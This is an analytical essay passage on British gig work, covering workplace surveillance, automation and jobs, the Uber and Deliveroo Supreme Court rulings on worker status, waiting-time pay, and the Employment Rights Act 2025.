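Some of the closest monitoring is in Amazon's delivery vans. *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to AI* (2026) calls the driver a "reverse centaur", a person who serves as the body for a machine's head. Cameras in the cab track the driver's eyes, and the driver loses points for looking in the wrong direction. The cameras also track the driver's mouth, because the rules forbid singing.

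### Does control lead to replacement?

Harris treats software's control of workers and their replacement by robots as one process. This is sensible, because a company that has divided a job into short, identical movements and timed each one has already done part of the work of designing a machine to do it. According to The Independent, Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that supplies Apple and Samsung, replaced more than 60,000 factory workers in China with robots around 2016. One of the Fairwork interviewees said automated picking was already taking away the jobs of colleagues who could not lift heavy things.

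Amazon's own history fits Harris's prediction less neatly. It bought its main robot maker in 2012, when it had 88,400 employees, according to its annual reports. By the end of 2021 it had about 1.6 million. Its robots and staff both increased over those nine years, because the machines helped Amazon sell so much more that it needed extra people. Its workforce then shrank slightly, to about 1.56 million at the end of 2024, while its robots went from 750,000 in the Fairwork report to more than a million in the Independent's account. That is what the early part of Harris's prediction would look like, but Amazon had hired heavily during the pandemic, and its workforce might have stopped growing anyway.

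The Independent mentions reports that the robots will soon outnumber the staff. This is less decisive than it sounds, because many of the robots only carry shelves and a robot does not equal one worker. Newer models are better evidence of replacement, because they can help sort and pack orders, which people used to do by hand.

Amazon's headcount also doesn't include jobs lost elsewhere. Harris noted in 2020 that the company planned to hire 8,000 more people in Britain, where retail had lost 125,000 jobs in eight months. Lockdowns caused many of those losses, but he was right that an online retailer can hire people and still reduce the total amount of work in retail. He quoted an estimate that the average Amazon parcel needs only about a minute of human labour.

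The strongest evidence that employers can replace workers without first controlling them through software comes from offices. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), by Garrison Lovely, agrees with Harris that control and replacement are linked, and traces the link back to the first computers, whose designers had labour discipline in mind. But it also reports that Stanford economists, using payroll data, found a 16 per cent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI, in just over a year. These are mostly white-collar jobs, and few of the people in them had a scanner counting their idle minutes first, so employers seem able to skip the stage Harris described.

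Other writers think control is the bigger danger. Merchant (2026) argues in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that AI is mostly making workers miserable, not replacing tens of millions of them. In the Guardian article *Forget the AI job apocalypse*, Islam (2026) worries about a growing divide between people who use AI to extend their skills and people it monitors and directs. The Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor asks whether we are robotising ourselves in *The real risk of AI*, an interview by Allen. Merchant may soon look too relaxed about job losses if the fall in young people's employment spreads. But control can harm workers even if machines don't go on to replace them, as Uber's drivers found during the years when the company's self-driving cars were making little progress.

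Cheap labour weakens the case for buying a robot, as Paul Thompson argued about warehouses and delivery platforms. But self-employed drivers have no right to redundancy pay, so once a robot becomes cheaper, a company can stop sending them orders. Some work is only partly automated. Hyphen describes a man named Cermoch whose clients wanted him to correct a machine's output for 70 per cent less than he used to earn. When Amazon's cameras cannot confirm whether a worker has put an item in the right place, Amazon sends the footage to human reviewers, whom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced to India and Costa Rica.

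The difference matters to anyone deciding what to demand from an employer now, because a campaign for a slower rate could look like a waste of effort if warehouse workers really are placeholders. Amazon's British staff still protested. Some walked out in August 2022 when the company offered them an extra 50p an hour, and workers later held more than 30 days of official strikes under the slogan "we are not robots". Amazon also had to raise its minimum starting pay three times between April 2023 and April 2024, from £10.50 to £12.30 an hour at the lower end, even though it supposedly would not need these workers for long. High inflation and competition for staff probably account for some of the increase.

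## How does his argument stand up to the rulings and campaigns on worker status?

In his September 2016 essay, Harris called Labour's promises to bring back secure work "either naive or dishonest", yet he also said that regulation should make working lives more bearable. These views are compatible, because a courier who wins the minimum wage has a better job even if nobody guarantees her any deliveries tomorrow. But Harris's position assumes that regulation cannot provide real security, and judges, unions and ministers have spent the ten years since testing how much security it can provide.

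Harris has apparently written nothing substantial about the Uber or Deliveroo rulings, the Taylor review of working practices or the Employment Rights Act 2025. He comes closest in his November 2020 report on Amazon, where he describes the GMB union's efforts there.

His essay claims that the new economy scatters workers, but it appeared when some of them were organising. A few weeks earlier, Deliveroo riders in London had gone on strike against a plan to pay them by the delivery instead of by the hour. In October 2016 an employment tribunal ruled that Uber's drivers were workers, a category in British law between employee and self-employed. In November the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB), a small union with many courier members, asked Deliveroo to negotiate with it. A reporter for Prospect later joined a protest in which the union's president cycled at the head of a crowd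 of riders. None of this matches the membership of a steelworks branch, but riders who wait outside the same restaurants every evening do get to know each other.

### Why Uber's drivers won

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, who drove for Uber in London, brought the test case. Uber argued that it only supplied technology and that its London subsidiary acted as a booking agent, so each ride was a contract between driver and passenger. The company lost at the tribunal and at every appeal, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed its final appeal in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021).

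British law counts people as workers if they personally do work for someone who is not their client or customer. Uber relied on its written agreements, under which the drivers ran their own businesses. Lord Leggatt, who gave the only judgment, thought it wrong to start from those documents. Parliament passed these laws to protect people with little say over their terms, and a company that drafts the contract could otherwise draft its way out of them. He looked at how much control Uber had in practice, and in the full judgment, which The National Archives publishes, he picked out five kinds:

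- Uber set the fares and its own cut. In theory a driver could charge less, but according to the tribunal's findings in the Court of Appeal's *Uber BV & ors v Aslam & ors* (2018), Uber still took its fee on the full recommended fare, so the discount came out of the driver's pocket.
- Uber wrote the contract terms, and drivers had no say in them.
- Uber limited a driver's freedom to refuse work. The app hid the destination until the passenger was in the car, and it locked out drivers who turned down too many requests for ten minutes. An internal Uber document called this a "penalty".
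- Uber supervised the driving. It decided which cars were acceptable, gave directions through the app and used passengers' ratings to warn drivers and eventually get rid of them.
- Uber kept drivers and passengers apart, so that a driver could not build up regular customers.

Lord Leggatt contrasted Uber with a website for booking hotels. A hotel's owner sets the price and decides what sort of hotel to run. Guests use ratings to choose a hotel, and they can ring it directly next time. Uber's passengers cannot choose their driver from a list, so a driver with excellent ratings cannot charge more for them. He concluded that drivers could earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's standards.

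Uber's best point was that drivers could work whenever they liked, or not at all. The court accepted this but did not think it settled whether drivers were workers. Fruit pickers and casual waiters may also have no obligations between jobs, yet they can still be workers during each job.

The Uber ruling goes against Harris's fatalism about technology, because the features of app work that he and others found most oppressive, such as the ratings and lock-outs, were the drivers' best evidence in court. A minicab firm that took bookings by telephone and left its drivers alone would have been harder to beat. In one older case that Uber cited, the drivers paid the firm a weekly fee and kept the whole fare.

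The victory's limits also fit Harris's distinction quite well. Drivers' jobs became more bearable but remained insecure, because the victory neither obliged Uber to offer anyone work nor gave drivers an employee's protection against dismissal.

### The argument over waiting time

In March 2021 Uber offered its 70,000 British drivers holiday pay and the minimum wage. It calculated the wage only from the moment a driver accepted a trip, which left out the time spent waiting for one.

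Suppose a driver is logged on for ten hours, spends six of them on trips and clears £90 after costs. She has earned £15 an hour if only the trips count, as in Uber's method, but £9 an hour if all ten hours count. The minimum wage for people aged 21 and over has been £12.71 since April 2026, so she is above it only by Uber's method. The minimum for all ten hours would be £127.10, which is £37.10 more than she made. Over 200 such days, the shortfall would be £7,420.

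The Supreme Court upheld the tribunal's finding that Uber drivers were working whenever they had the app on, were in the area where they were licensed to drive, and were ready to accept trips. Lord Leggatt drew on a European case about firefighters who had to stay within eight minutes of the station. Their standby time at home counted as working time, and he thought a driver waiting in her car was in a similar position. Uber's welcome pack for new drivers had described logging on as "going on duty".

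But Uber also objected that a driver who has a rival's app open while she waits may not be at Uber's disposal, and he found this point difficult. He said the answer depended on the facts, and nobody had given the tribunal evidence of any competing app in London in 2016. A driver who now keeps two apps running has a weaker claim to pay for those four hours, and it isn't obvious which company she should claim it from.

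The New Statesman (2021) pointed out that this unpaid time benefits passengers, who are only ever a few minutes from a car because drivers are sitting nearby earning nothing. Frances O'Grady, then head of the TUC, compared the drivers to men at a factory gate bidding for a day's work.

### Why Deliveroo's riders lost

The IWGB wanted Deliveroo to bargain over pay and conditions for riders in Camden and Kentish Town. When the company refused, the union went to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise a union only if the union's members count as workers.

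Shortly before the hearing, Deliveroo gave the riders a new contract that loosened its control over them and let them send someone else to do a delivery without asking permission. According to the UK Labour Law Blog (2024), they could not send anyone Deliveroo had dropped for breaking its agreement, had to say if the substitute used a different kind of vehicle, and remained responsible for the work. The substitution clause was close to pointless, because a rider who did not want to work could log off. Yet the committee found it genuine, and the courts accepted it as valid even if Deliveroo had introduced it only to defeat the claim.

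To count as a worker in law, a person must have agreed to do the job personally, and a rider who can hand it to almost anybody has not agreed to that. Uber's drivers did not have this problem, because the company allowed only the registered driver to use an account.

The High Court had let the union argue only that refusing it recognition breached the riders' human rights. The UK Supreme Court's *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023) therefore decided the narrower question of whether Deliveroo riders had an employment relationship under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges unanimously held that the riders did not. They considered a nearly unlimited right to send a substitute "totally inconsistent" with such a relationship. They also relied on the committee's findings that Deliveroo did not drop riders for refusing orders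 and did not mind if they worked for competitors. Uber punished drivers for refusing too many trips, so the substitution clause was not the only difference between the two companies.

The 2023 judgment dealt with union recognition for one group of Deliveroo riders under a particular contract. It did not decide whether riders can claim the minimum wage, though people sometimes think it prevents all such claims. A tribunal hearing a wage claim would still want to consider the substitution clause in that contract.

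The case does little to support Harris. Deliveroo was a new kind of company escaping an old kind of law, but it did so by rewriting a contract, which its lawyers could have done before smartphones existed. The defeat also didn't shut unions out. In May 2022, while the case was still going on, Deliveroo had voluntarily agreed to negotiate over pay with the GMB, the union Harris had watched struggle at Amazon. The riders stayed self-employed under that deal, and the IWGB, which had done most of the campaigning, was not part of it.

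### What the Employment Rights Act changed

Labour had once promised to deal with the status problem directly. LabourList's *We will legislate to protect gig economy workers* (2022) set out the party's plan to class everyone except the genuinely self-employed as workers, with sick pay, holiday pay and protection from unfair dismissal from the first day. Couriers would have had these rights without needing to win a case about substitutes.

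The Employment Rights Act, which became law in December 2025, does not change the categories of worker status. While the bill was still in parliament, Tribune complained in *Labour Must Pull in the Workers' Direction* (2025) that gig workers would remain "in legal limbo", and named Deliveroo and the parcel company Hermes as firms that had used the gaps in the law.

The Act does more for people whose status is already clear. Since April 2026, sick pay has started on the first day of illness and covered the lowest earners, whom the old rules left out. From January 2027, employees will need six months in a job, instead of two years, to claim unfair dismissal. The government had promised this protection from the first day of a job, but settled for six months after a long fight in the House of Lords. In return, the protection will start sooner than under the original timetable, which PoliticsHome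 noted was late 2027.

Besides the right to guaranteed hours, people on zero-hours contracts will gain the right to reasonable notice of shifts and to some payment when an employer cancels one at short notice. In *Low Pay Britain 2025*, Cominetti and McCurdy (2025) thought low-paid workers stood to gain most from the reforms, but said much of the detail on insecure hours was missing.

Guaranteed hours are the hardest part of the Act to reconcile with Harris's essay, because they would do more than make an insecure job bearable. Someone who regularly works 30 hours a week could gain a contractual right to those hours. If that works, Labour's promise of secure work was less naive than he thought. Employers could still avoid the cost by hiring fewer people or calling them self-employed, and nobody can know how many will do so until the rules come into force.

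Tribune's *From the Docks to Deliveroo* (2023) argues that gig work is nothing new, because precarious work was normal for most people before the unions grew in the late nineteenth century. Dockers used to gather at the gates each morning and hope that a foreman would pick them. In 1947 a statutory scheme gave registered dockers a guaranteed payment for turning up, even when there was no ship to unload. Unions and legislation had made a casual job much more secure, which is roughly what Harris thought Labour could no longer promise. Most of the dockers' jobs disappeared after shipping containers arrived, and Harris feared something similar for drivers.

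Reform of worker status itself has got no further than the consultation that closes in January 2027. Its proposal to let control outweigh a substitution clause is close to what Matthew Taylor recommended to Theresa May's government in 2017. *Considering the Taylor Review* (Lehdonvirta, 2017) explains that Taylor wanted to keep the middle category, rename it "dependent contractor" and give more weight to control. Making the business disprove a claim would extend a rule already in minimum wage law, which presumes that the claimant qualifies unless the employer shows otherwise.

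These changes would help Deliveroo's riders, but I doubt they would settle their status. The riders could refuse orders without penalty and work for a competitor on the same evening, and Deliveroo could cite both facts as evidence that it did not control them. It could also point out that riders choose their own hours, though the same argument failed for Uber. A tribunal would have to weigh these points against the company's power to set pay.

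### The case against reclassification

The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank, opposed the Uber ruling in *The court ruling on Uber is bad news*, arguing that an arrangement that suits the company, its customers and its drivers needs no correction. It also argued that Uber had not made secure jobs casual, since the business did not exist before the app. Denham, in *Is this the end of the gig economy?*, predicted that people would come to see the drivers' new rights as a "Pyrrhic victory", though she blamed the government for failing to sort out the categories.

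The argument is strongest on waiting time. An extra driver logged on at a quiet hour costs Uber almost nothing, so it can let anyone log on whenever they like. If it owed each driver £12.71 an hour, it would have a good reason to limit numbers, make people book shifts or send them home when trade was slow. Drivers who kept their places would earn more, but the others would lose the freedom that may have attracted them.

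The IEA supports its case with a 2018 survey of 1,001 Uber drivers in London, led by economists at the Oxford Martin School. Eighty per cent of the drivers rated the freedom to choose their hours above holiday pay or a guaranteed minimum wage. Carl Frey, whose forecasts about automation Harris has quoted, co-wrote the study. Two of his co-authors worked for Uber, and the company supplied its records of drivers' hours and earnings. Uber's involvement is a reason for caution, but those records are hard to get any other way. According to them, the median driver earned about £11 after costs for each hour logged on, including time spent waiting, when the minimum wage was £7.83. Drivers were both more satisfied with their lives and more anxious than other London workers.

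The University of Bristol's *Gig Rights and Gig Wrongs* (2023) gives a much bleaker picture. Alex Wood and colleagues surveyed 510 people across the British gig economy, including drivers, delivery riders and remote freelancers. Just over half earned less than the minimum wage. Average pay was £8.97 an hour, when the adult minimum had just risen to £10.42. Respondents wanted basic rights such as the minimum wage, holiday and sick pay, and protection from unfair dismissal. The University of Cambridge's *Riders and drivers in the UK gig economy suffer anxiety*, a summary of research on similar workers, also reports worries about unfair ratings, physical pain and hours of unpaid waiting.

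The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. One sampled a single company's drivers in the country's richest city, while the other also included riders and data-entry workers but was too small to represent all these groups reliably. Bristol's figure for low pay, about half, is also twice ReWAGE's upper estimate of a quarter, so I would not treat it as a national figure.

The questions differed too. The Oxford survey asked drivers to rank flexibility against employment rights, and people can easily prefer flexibility while wanting both. Joe Durbidge had been a full-time courier for four years when he wrote *My experience working in the gig economy* for the magazine Red Pepper. He says flexibility first drew him to Deliveroo and is still one of the main reasons he does the work.

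The Supreme Court's ruling left drivers free to log on when they liked, so they did not have to choose between flexibility and workers' rights. Uber's drivers have had the minimum wage and holiday pay since 2021 and still set their own hours, which counts against the gloomier predictions. But Uber has kept its costs down by not paying drivers for most of the time they spend waiting, so the IEA's warning about flexibility has not yet been fully tested.
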